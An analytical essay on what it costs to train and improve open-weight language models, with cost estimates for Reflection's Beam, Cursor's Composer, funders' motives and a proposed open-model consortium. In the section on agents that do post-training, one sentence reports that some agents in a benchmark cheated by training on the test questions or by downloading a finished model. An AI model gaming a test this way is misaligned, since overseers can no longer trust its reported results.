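Results from 2026 don't settle whether larger runs soon reach a plateau. Cheng and colleagues fitted their curves to 200 steps of training and then continued to 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on maths kept improving roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling added about the same amount. The one trained on maths and programming began to level off. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's report that Muse Spark's training scores rose with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning steps. Over a limited range, a logarithmic curve looks almost identical to one that levels off, so a lab can't tell from a short run how close the plateau is.

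Even if performance doesn't plateau, logarithmic gains get expensive, because each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Labs can afford such increases while reinforcement learning takes a few per cent of their training compute. A lab that already spends as much on it as on pretraining would find the next tenfold increase very hard to pay for.

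### More work at run time

A model can also do better without further training if its operator spends more compute on each answer, most simply by letting it reason for longer. Yang selected problems on which trained models had an advantage with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On these, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. On problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the 64,000-token limit raised the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

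Scaffolding is software around a model that divides a task into parts, stores notes and lets the model test and revise its work. Davidson and colleagues describe a scaffold called LATS, which let GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with basic prompting on a programming benchmark. GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain was above 10. But LATS needed about 80 times as much compute per problem. In another example, a second model scored 100 candidate solutions to a maths problem and picked the best. The gain was above 26, but this method took about 200 times as much compute to run.

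Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer. A programmer can run tests on 100 versions of a function, but nobody has an equally good test for 100 research plans. Gains measured on older models also can't simply be added to today's models, because reinforcement learning has already taught today's models to reason step by step and often to use tools. Search would still help a frozen base model by giving it access to facts that appeared after pretraining.

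### Composer and its borrowed base

The strongest example of a product built on someone else's open model is Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. When Cursor launched it in March 2026, the announcement didn't mention that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* (Particle.news) reports that a developer found a reference to the Kimi model in Cursor's programming interface, and that a co-founder then acknowledged the omission. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

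Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining, with an emphasis on code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, explains that the reinforcement learning closely imitated the real Cursor environment. Cursor also found that the better the model predicted text after continued pretraining, the more it gained from reinforcement learning. A company can therefore improve an old base model's knowledge of a field before starting reinforcement learning, and the quality of that knowledge still affects the result.

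Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint. It came third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents and first on one of its hard programming tests, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article. This is good evidence that an outside company can turn an open base model into a coding system close to the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about general ability, because Cursor trained the model for a single kind of work.

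It also took a lot of compute. A Cursor vice president quoted by Particle.news said that about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base. Cursor says additional training accounts for 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5. Both figures are the company's own and include the continued pretraining. They imply a big change from 2023, when enhancements took little compute.

| Model or method | Added training as a share of the base's |
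|---|---|
| Enhancements surveyed in 2023 | usually under 1% |
| R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% |
| Composer 2 | about 300% |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% |

Davidson and colleagues' point that many organisations can improve a frontier model still holds for small improvements, but very few can spend several times the cost of the base model. The improved model also may not stay open. Cursor, for example, has described its methods but offers Composer 2.5 only through its own editor and hasn't disclosed the additional training data.

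Cursor has the most experience of any company in extending an open base model, but it has decided that its next big improvement should come from a new base. It is working with SpaceXAI to train a significantly larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. Cursor may simply be taking advantage of the chips it can now use.

### AI agents that do the post-training

A shortage of skilled labour also limits what outsiders can do, and AI agents might ease it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests this by giving an agent a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The agent has to find or create training data, choose a method and train the model.

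In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers post-trained themselves. Agents did better on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, which was higher than the score of Google's own version. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of making one.

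By November the gap looked smaller. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the base models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that model's average from 4.5% to 36.5%, while Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 44.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8% and Kimi K3 30.3%. The March averages cover several base models, so comparing them with these figures gives only a rough measure of progress. Still, Kimi K3 nearly matched Opus 4.8, which suggests that open labs would not depend on closed agents for this kind of work.

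Researchers have also improved results by giving agents more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists systems that organise the search for data or separate planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself provides practice tasks so that a model can learn to do post-training.

All of this evidence comes from small models and short runs. Reproducing a known level of performance on a 4-billion-parameter model is far easier than improving a trillion-parameter model beyond what its makers achieved. For now, agents are more likely to help many groups specialise existing models than to advance the frontier.

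### How long a frozen base could last

Nobody has frozen a large base model and measured how long developers could keep improving it, but we can make a rough estimate from Composer 2.5. If Cursor added 85% of the model's total training compute, it raised the total to about 6.7 times the base model's. Under the Institute for Progress's rule that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, that equals about nine months of progress. However, the rule compares whole labs and may not fit a single model, and Cursor concentrated on coding. Newer open models have also had more post-training before release, which leaves less to gain from adding more.

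A reasonable central estimate is that post-training can add nine months of progress, at the recent pace, to an open base model's performance in coding, maths and other work that a program can check. Anything from three months to two years is plausible. The low end applies if current models are already near their ceilings, and the high end if developers keep finding new training tasks that lead to further gains. For work that is hard to grade automatically, half as much progress seems more likely, and the estimate is even more uncertain.

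Improvement would then gradually slow. Continuing the same way for another nine months would bring the total to about 44 times the base's original compute, nearly all of it spent while the model's size and much of its knowledge stayed the same. Well before then, a lab with the money would do better to pretrain a larger model. The open models already released could therefore come close to today's closed frontier in some fields, but going far beyond it would probably require someone to pay for a new base.

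## What a frontier-scale open training run costs

Beam, which the American startup Reflection released in October 2026, is the best-documented recent attempt to build a new open base model. Renting the chips for its two main training stages would cost roughly $50 million. But Reflection has also signed a contract for computing power at $150 million a month, and most of the difference between the two figures is the cost of running a lab.

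### Counting operations

Researchers estimate the pretraining compute of a language model with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026) reports that Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so

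6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If Beam used all its parameters for every token, pretraining would have taken 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times as much. The mixture-of-experts design is therefore a large part of why a startup can afford to train a model this size. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, also works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so Beam's pretraining used no more compute than the run DeepSeek completed almost two years earlier.

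The rule is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because Reflection measures that stage in attempts, and an attempt might be a few hundred tokens long or a few hundred thousand.

### Counting chips

Chip-hours cover both stages. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in under four weeks, according to Thanh Niên's *Xuất hiện mô hình AI 500 tỉ tham số*. It then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 of the same chips, as Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports. Four weeks is 672 hours, so

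pretraining: 6,144 × 672 ≈ 4.1 million chip-hours

reinforcement learning: 10,500 × 672 ≈ 7.1 million chip-hours

Beam's training run totals at most about 11.2 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek's V3 report priced its older H800 chips at $2 an hour, and at that rate Beam's run would cost at most about $22 million. GB300s are much faster but cost more to rent. Each extra dollar an hour adds up to about $11 million, so at an assumed rate of $5 an hour, the run would cost at most about $56 million.

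The two methods don't agree very well. Dividing Beam's 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by its pretraining hours gives about 2.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per chip per second. Nvidia rates the GB300 at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips apparently did useful work at 9% of their top speed. Meta got about 40% when it trained Llama 3.1-405B. At that efficiency, Reflection's cluster would have finished in six days.

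Some of the gap is probably error in the estimate. "Under four weeks" could mean three, and the rule leaves out attention, which takes a lot of compute on long texts. Mynavi News reports that Reflection extended Beam's context to a million tokens in a later phase, and the total may include those chip-hours. The rest is likely to be real inefficiency. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, which must constantly send tokens to one another, and each expert gets only a small batch of work. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) relays Reflection's claim that it had practically no downtime, which, if true, makes breakdowns a less likely cause.

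Chip-hours are a better guide than FLOP to what a lab has to pay, because the owner of the chips charges for idle time too. FLOP are more useful for comparing models trained on different hardware.

Reinforcement learning makes the difference between the two even larger. Thanh Niên reports that about 110,000 attempts were under way at once on average. Reflection finished more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, so if that average held, the average attempt lasted at most about 44 minutes. During an attempt, the model writes code, waits for it to run, reads the result and tries again. It produces text one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

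Running the code also takes ordinary processors. Marshall reports that Reflection's use of them peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs, in 23 clusters rented from Google and Amazon. At an assumed two cents an hour each, running that many for the full four weeks would cost $12 million. The actual cost should be lower because this was the peak, but counting only AI chips would leave it out entirely.

According to Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), Reflection says scores were still climbing when the run ended. Nobody outside the company had checked that at the time. If it's true, Reflection could have improved the model by training longer, at a cost of about $9 million a week on the $5 assumption.

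Beam isn't at the frontier, even among open models. It scored 80.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 90.6. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek's model has only 16 billion active parameters, so a lack of pretraining compute probably doesn't explain Beam's weaker score. Beam was Reflection's first model, whereas established labs have already paid for the experience of training earlier ones.

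Arcee, a smaller American company, shows how little a lab can spend and still produce a respectable model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Arcee trained it on 2,048 chips, according to NVIDIA, and Data Phoenix reports that the project took six months and cost about $20 million. The model was comparable to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, which were already behind the frontier. The Decoder reports that Arcee spent roughly half its venture capital on the model and had to cut post-training short because its time on the cluster was limited.

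### Open and closed runs compared

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and labels its confidence in each. The table combines some of these with results from the six-times rule. The rule's results for four recent open models rest on the assumption that each trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, as Beam did. NVIDIA gives the active parameters of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as 95 billion, and Marshall gives those of Meta's Muse Spark Open as 42 billion.

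| Model | Weights | Compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | rule, pretraining only |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely |
| GLM-4.7 | open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, likely |
| Muse Spark Open | open | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | rule, assumed tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | rule, assumed tokens |
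| Qwen3.8-Max | open | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | rule, assumed tokens |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | rule, assumed tokens |
| GPT-4 | closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, likely |
| GPT-5 | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI, speculative |
| Grok 4 | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI, speculative |

The assumed figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since some labs train on far more text than others. Even so, they suggest that open runs have started to grow after a flat period. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 took only 5.8 × 10²⁴ the following January. Kimi K3 probably took more than twice as much as K2.5. That would still be less than a quarter of the guess for GPT-5, a closed model released almost a year earlier.

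Training with more compute doesn't always produce a better model. GPT-5 took an estimated 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to Kimi K2.5's 148. Grok 4 scores 147 with an estimated 86 times Kimi K2.5's compute, though that estimate is speculative and Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Later models also benefit from better methods, and labs that are behind can learn from the leader's outputs, so Kimi K2.5's low compute use is not a good forecast of what an open lab could do alone.

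At Beam's efficiency, an open lab would need about 82 million chip-hours to pretrain a model with as much compute as GPT-5. At $5 per chip-hour, that would cost $410 million, or less than three months of Reflection's contract. Matching Grok 4's compute would take about 620 million chip-hours and cost $3.1 billion, or more than 20 months of the contract. Using the chips more efficiently could cut both figures by half or more.

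The price of one large run shouldn't stop a well-funded open lab from reaching the 2025 frontier, and probably wouldn't stop it from reaching one that had stalled somewhat higher. But the closed labs' next models will be larger. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to soon have data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each, and an open lab wouldn't have these even if a slowdown left them idle.

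### The rest of the bill

Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reports that Reflection will pay $150 million a month for GB300s and other hardware in the Colossus 2 data centre from July 2026 through 2029, after an initial period of lower use. The full rate would total $6.3 billion over 42 months. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) reports that Reflection added a second deal in July, worth more than $1 billion over the same period.

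Together the contracts exceed the roughly $4.7 billion that Reflection has raised, so it will need more money to pay for them in full. But according to 董, in *英伟达重金力捧！“美版DeepSeek”即将发布开源模型*, either side can end the SpaceX agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Reflection's firm commitment under that agreement is therefore about six months of payments, or at most $900 million.

Beam's two main stages took about two months. Two months of the SpaceX contract at the full rate cost $300 million, more than five times the $56 million estimated for Beam's chips. Not all of the difference is overhead for Beam, because Reflection is already training a larger model. But a lab can't rent chips and employ staff only for the weeks of a final run.

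Labs use most of their compute for experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on serving its models and $5 billion on research and training. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models it released, and MiniMax and Zhipu also spend more on experiments than on final runs.

Reflection's own figures offer some support for this. It used about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computers in which a model practises, but the final run included little more than 100 million attempts. Grading accounts for some of the other 1.2 billion sandboxes, and Marshall reports that the total also includes evaluations and experiments.

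This part of the cost would probably grow if an open lab reached the frontier and had no closed lab to learn from. A lab that budgeted only for the final run and a few trial runs could reproduce last year's frontier models, but it would have little money left to find the next advance.

Final runs can also fail, or go wrong for long enough to waste a lot of money. Deutscher reports that Reflection built a system that detects certain faults in the data, returns the run to an earlier saved state and continues from there. The lab then loses days of training instead of weeks. Building such a system and testing it on expensive chips also adds to the cost.

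Data is harder to price. Reflection used licensed datasets as well as public text, and its reinforcement learning used nearly a million practice environments. At an average of $50 each, the environments would cost almost as much as all the chip time. The real average could be far lower, since software can generate many environments, or far higher if the tasks need an expert to write and check them.

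Staff cost less than computing at this scale. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection has about 230 employees. If they earned an average of $350,000, which is what a junior researcher makes at OpenAI and Anthropic, the payroll would be about $80 million a year, or about two weeks of the SpaceX contract.

Serving is the one large cost an open lab can avoid. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six to train on one, so Beam would have to process about 71 trillion tokens for its users before serving took as many operations as pretraining. An early version of Arcee's Trinity Large handled 3.37 trillion in its first two months on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. At that rate, Beam would need three and a half years. A closed lab with hundreds of millions of users reaches that point much sooner and has to keep paying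 for serving even if it stops training. An open lab can leave serving to other companies, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, but it then gives up much of the revenue. Four companies on OpenRouter were selling Meta's model a day after its release.

### Training without a single data centre

Open developers could perhaps avoid the big contract by pooling hardware they already have, but communication between the machines makes this difficult. In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average their corrections to keep the copies identical.

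For a model of Beam's size, one set of corrections at two bytes per parameter is about a terabyte, which takes more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit internet connection. If Reflection used 50 million tokens per step, which is only a guess, it had to complete a step roughly every five seconds.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, avoids much of this problem. Each site trains alone for several hundred steps and then shares only the overall change in its weights. With 500 steps between exchanges, Beam's sites would need to communicate about every 42 minutes. The terabyte would still take too long to send, but rounding each number to four bits would cut the data to a quarter of its size and the transfer time to 33 minutes. A faster connection, which a university or company can usually get, would also help.

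But the copies drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Training at more sites or averaging less often makes this worse. An open network also has to handle computers that drop out or run slowly, and participants who deliberately send bad corrections.

Memory is a harder limit for volunteers. With a standard optimiser, training needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 8 terabytes for Beam. That would fill about 30 GB300s, or more than 300 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, before any computation began. Splitting one copy of the model between hundreds of homes would mean sending intermediate results over the internet for every batch of tokens, the kind of traffic DiLoCo was designed to avoid. A pool would realistically be made up of organisations with whole racks of chips. Reflection's pretraining cluster was equivalent to about 85 racks.

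Actual decentralised runs have been much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens at sites on several continents, which works out to 6 × 10²² FLOP by the rule. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and its developers called it the largest run of its kind. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 less than two years later, but still only a seventh of Beam's pretraining compute and less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-5.

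Reinforcement learning suits a scattered network better because most of the work is generating attempts. A site that only generates attempts downloads new weights from time to time and sends back text, without having to exchange corrections. Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way in 2025, and Reflection already spreads its sandboxes over 23 clusters. Beam's reinforcement learning took more chip time than its pretraining, so a pool of modest data centres could do a large part of the total computation.

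For now, though, even specialists in pooling scattered chips choose one big cluster when they can get it. Prime Intellect and Arcee trained Trinity Large together on chips joined by InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network. Pooling could matter more if the law made large clusters hard to use, since chips in 85 places are harder to find and count than chips in one. A training run would still need about as many chips, and somebody would have to pay for them.

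## Who pays for open models, and why

A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then gives it away has to earn the money back another way. Nvidia expects to earn it from chips and Alibaba from cloud computing. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their own models but also depend on investors. Governments and charities pay for a few models without expecting a profit. These funders would react in different ways if closed labs slowed down.

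### Nvidia's reasons for giving models away

Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. The figure, which comes from a regulatory filing, probably covers more than open models. The filing lists agreements to rent cloud computing for research and for DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for renting computers to others, according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. Even half of the money would come to $2.6 billion a year, more than the $1.8 billion a year that Reflection's contract with SpaceX costs at its full rate.

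In November 2026 Nvidia told investors that it has committed more than $100 billion over five years to its own data centres and cloud capacity, and that it expects to use a growing share of this for training open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. If a tenth of the commitment went to training open models, that would be about $2 billion a year.

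The business case for open models is that users still pay to run them, even though the models are free. 鲍 points out in *英伟达开源战略升级* that three direct customers accounted for 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Some of them may be server makers or distributors that sell on to many users, but Nvidia's position is still uncomfortable because the biggest buyers of AI chips are also developing their own. Amazon says nearly a million of its Trainium 2 chips serve Claude, and Google has its TPUs. Thousands of smaller customers running many different models would find it much harder to replace Nvidia's general-purpose chips with custom ones.

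Giving models away only helps sell hardware if the models are good. 鲍 argues that a model far behind the closed ones would attract people who want to experiment, but no bank or manufacturer would buy a cluster to run it. Staff on the project expected the largest Nemotron 4 to have at least a trillion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor. Nvidia will release a smaller version first, in early 2027.

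Nvidia also pays for other companies' models. In 2025 it took part in a $2 billion funding round that valued Reflection at $8 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Reflection Wants to Deliver America’s Most Powerful Open-Weight AI*. Reflection spends much of its money renting Nvidia chips, so the investment supports demand for those chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent more than $70 billion in one fiscal year on shares in partners and customers, and that critics call such deals circular.

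Several things could make Nvidia stop funding open models. Nvidia warns in its annual report that open models could reduce demand for its products if people run them on competitors' hardware. DeepSeek already plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, adds that Nemotron could become good enough to annoy Nvidia's largest customers, or that those customers could switch to their own chips and leave Nvidia without the spare cash. Nvidia might also do so well that it keeps the best model for itself.

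Nvidia's commitment to open models may also depend on Jensen Huang. Mint reports that when he left the chief executive's job for 11 days in late 2026, supporters of open models wondered whether the company would remain as committed without him.

### Meta, Alibaba and the price of a complement

A complement is something people use with a company's main product. If the complement gets cheaper, demand for the main product usually rises, and no rival can charge for access to it. Google gave away Android and Chrome for this reason. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who described them as expensive moats around Google's search business.

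Meta released Llama for the same reason. It earns its money from advertising, so it could give away a model that OpenAI and Google wanted to sell. Lambert thinks this reasoning is hard to sustain when taking part costs billions of dollars. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, but it returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer and has also released Muse Spark Open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an unnamed "major US lab" that returned to open weights that summer, presumably Meta. Meta can easily afford to provide open models, but it isn't a dependable source of them because it changed its policy twice in five months.

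Alibaba has a more direct reason to release open models because it sells cloud computing. Developers who build on its Qwen models may go on to rent its servers. Hugging Face hosts more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

Most of this benefit probably comes from the smaller Qwen models. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, think Alibaba's small models have been excellent and its biggest ones less so. Alibaba kept some of the biggest closed, including Qwen3-Max, but announced in July 2026 that the next one would be open, within days of a speech in which China's president, Xi Jinping, endorsed open source as a strategy. The timing suggests political encouragement but doesn't prove it. Alibaba could close its largest models again and still keep much of the benefit to its cloud business.

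Tencent has also loosened its licence terms. Its earlier licences excluded users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but its latest Hunyuan model is under the permissive Apache licence.

The first signatories of July's open letter defending open weights broadly fit these motives. Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reports that they included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI signed only later, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Signing costs nothing, so it is poor evidence that a company will pay for a large open model.

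### Start-ups and their investors

Releasing a good model is a cheap way for a young company to become known. Lambert notes that it can win many users without a sales team or a marketing campaign, and that many AI companies have raised money after achieving less. Chinese labs have raised the largest recent sums.

DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund and took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 20 billion of that. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan in its second round, but reports in October put the total at 80 billion or more. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (刘, 2026) gives the final figure as about 105.5 billion yuan, or roughly $16 billion. DeepSeek has not confirmed that figure.

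Moonshot sought $1 billion to $2 billion last summer and raised $3.5 billion after releasing Kimi K3, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. The valuation was US$35 billion (the headline uses Singapore dollars). By October, Moonshot had closed another round at a valuation of about US$50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*.

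| Lab | Round | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | June 2026 | $7.4 billion | about $50 billion |
| DeepSeek | autumn 2026 | about $16 billion | about $90 billion |
| Moonshot | summer 2026 | $3.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Moonshot | autumn 2026 | undisclosed | about $50 billion |
| Reflection | 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion |

These sums are still small by closed frontier standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

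Moonshot's sales show that a company can release a model's weights for free and still sell access to the model. Its annual recurring revenue, projected from current subscriptions and other regular sales, rose from $200 million in April to about $1 billion by October. Most customers would rather pay for a convenient service than run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves. A $50 billion valuation is about 50 times that revenue, so investors are counting on enormous growth. If they come to believe that open weights prevent that growth, they will want Moonshot to stop releasing them.

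DeepSeek's investors would find it hard to insist on this. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that most of the June investors have no votes and can't sell their shares for five years. China's state AI fund was the exception and kept its votes, but it invested only about 980 million yuan, according to 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The investors in the second round got no votes either. Liang still owns 67.4% of the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising*. He has also told investors in at least one meeting that he will keep developing open models, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*.

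That promise will face more pressure after DeepSeek lists on the stock market, possibly in 2027. Analysts quoted in NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To Raise Over $12 Billion In Tencent-Backed Funding* doubt that DeepSeek can easily satisfy both shareholders who want profits and a national policy that favours low prices. DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. PYMNTS reports that it later cut prices again.

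Competition among open labs makes profits even harder to make. Shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell when DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. According to Lambert and Brand, MiniMax has made its licences increasingly restrictive, though Brand thought Xi's speech might lead the company to reconsider.

Other start-ups' reasons for releasing open models depend less on leading the field. Thinking Machines, an American company, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, and its open model Inkling gives customers something to fine-tune. The company therefore has little reason to close Inkling, but it doesn't need to reach the frontier either. Mistral, in France, released several open models before selling the first version of Mistral Large as a closed model in 2024. It is now one of the partners helping Nvidia build Nemotron 4.

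### Governments and charities

Public money pays for the most open models, but usually not for the strongest. Mozilla describes how a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. In the United States, Ai2 releases its Olmo models just as completely. Neither has to recover its costs from sales, so they have little reason to close their models. But they risk falling so far behind that their openness no longer matters for the frontier. Lambert says rising costs have already begun to push non-profits out of frontier-scale training, and Ai2 lost prominent staff in 2026.

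The Chinese state pays by buying shares in AI developers. State-backed investors supplied about $4 billion, or 27%, of DeepSeek's second funding round. They include China Mobile and China Telecom, which may be investing only for the return. China Mobile and a Beijing government fund have also invested in Moonshot, according to The Business Times' *China’s Moonshot AI in talks on pre-IPO funds at US$50 billion value*.

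This support could turn into control. Chinese regulators have reportedly opened a data-security investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot. If the government decided that a model was too valuable or too dangerous to publish, the founders' promises would have little effect.

The American government has mostly helped by finding customers and partners. It brokered a deal under which Reflection will help South Korea build its own AI systems. It has also set up a consortium for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science. Eleven companies have pledged it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion of this and OpenAI $200 million.

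The Genesis money isn't for training open models. But if all of it were computing time, it would pay for nearly six pretraining runs, each using GPT-5's estimated compute, at the cost and efficiency assumed for Beam. Competing companies can evidently contribute to a pool of that size when a government organises it.

### Lambert's case for a consortium

Lambert doubts that any of these payers will support near-frontier open models for long. He expects the cost of a competitive model to rise from millions of dollars to billions. As models improve, a company also gives up more revenue by giving away its best one instead of selling access to it. He therefore expects that, over time, more companies will release small, useful open models and fewer will release large ones near the frontier.

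He thought investors would put pressure on Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu first. Businesses that depended on open models would worry about who would release the next one. None could afford to train a model alone, but many would pay a tenth or a fiftieth of the cost. In return, they might influence the sizes of the models or get early access to prepare their own software.

Reflection's contract with SpaceX, for example, costs $1.8 billion a year. If companies split that evenly, ten would pay $180 million a year each, fifty would pay $36 million, and all 235 that signed the open-weights letter would pay less than $8 million.

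A consortium is hard to fund because companies can download the model without paying. Early access has to be worth the membership fee, but the longer members have the model to themselves, the less open it is. The consortium also has to decide what to build. Lambert himself says his instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a good model takes a single-minded team and a consortium has to please many users. He thinks economic pressure will eventually overcome this problem.

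Some of his readers were more doubtful. One argued that members would have to settle who governs the project and how they share intellectual property, and that previous attempts failed over these questions. Another predicted that members would keep their best ideas for their own products and treat the shared model as a minimum. I think the second problem is probably the harder one at the frontier, where a small improvement in training efficiency can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

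The Nemotron Coalition, which Nvidia started in March 2026, is the closest thing to Lambert's consortium. Its members include Mistral, the Korean internet company NAVER and the search company Perplexity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. Lambert sees it as an attempt to start a consortium with one rich company's money, so it would probably not survive if Nvidia lost interest. The Linux Foundation's Open Secure AI Alliance has more than 100 members, but it develops shared tools for safety and cyber defence. An Nvidia executive admitted to Tech.eu that even these members will ask whether sharing is in their own interest.

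Events since then have not gone quite as Lambert expected. Moonshot and DeepSeek have raised more money than ever, and several American companies have started releasing open models. In July he said he had expected rising costs to widen the gap between open and closed models, but the opposite seemed to be happening. He wondered whether Chinese labs get more for their money, so that a model costing Anthropic $10 billion might cost Moonshot $4 billion.

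A Moonshot engineer attributed the saving partly to the company trying to catch up rather than push the frontier. If that's right, much of the saving would disappear once an open lab had caught up. Lambert's forecast was also about the coming years, and investors' enthusiasm in 2026 doesn't show that these companies can pay for the models of 2029 out of profits.

### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

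The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, wants the closed labs to supply open models. The labs have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The institute proposes requiring any lab that uses this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have judged each one safe enough.

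The schedule is meant to let developers plan around the next American open model. American companies now release these models when it suits them, so developers often choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Regular releases would also let many hosting companies compete to serve the same American model, which would push its price towards the cost of computing.

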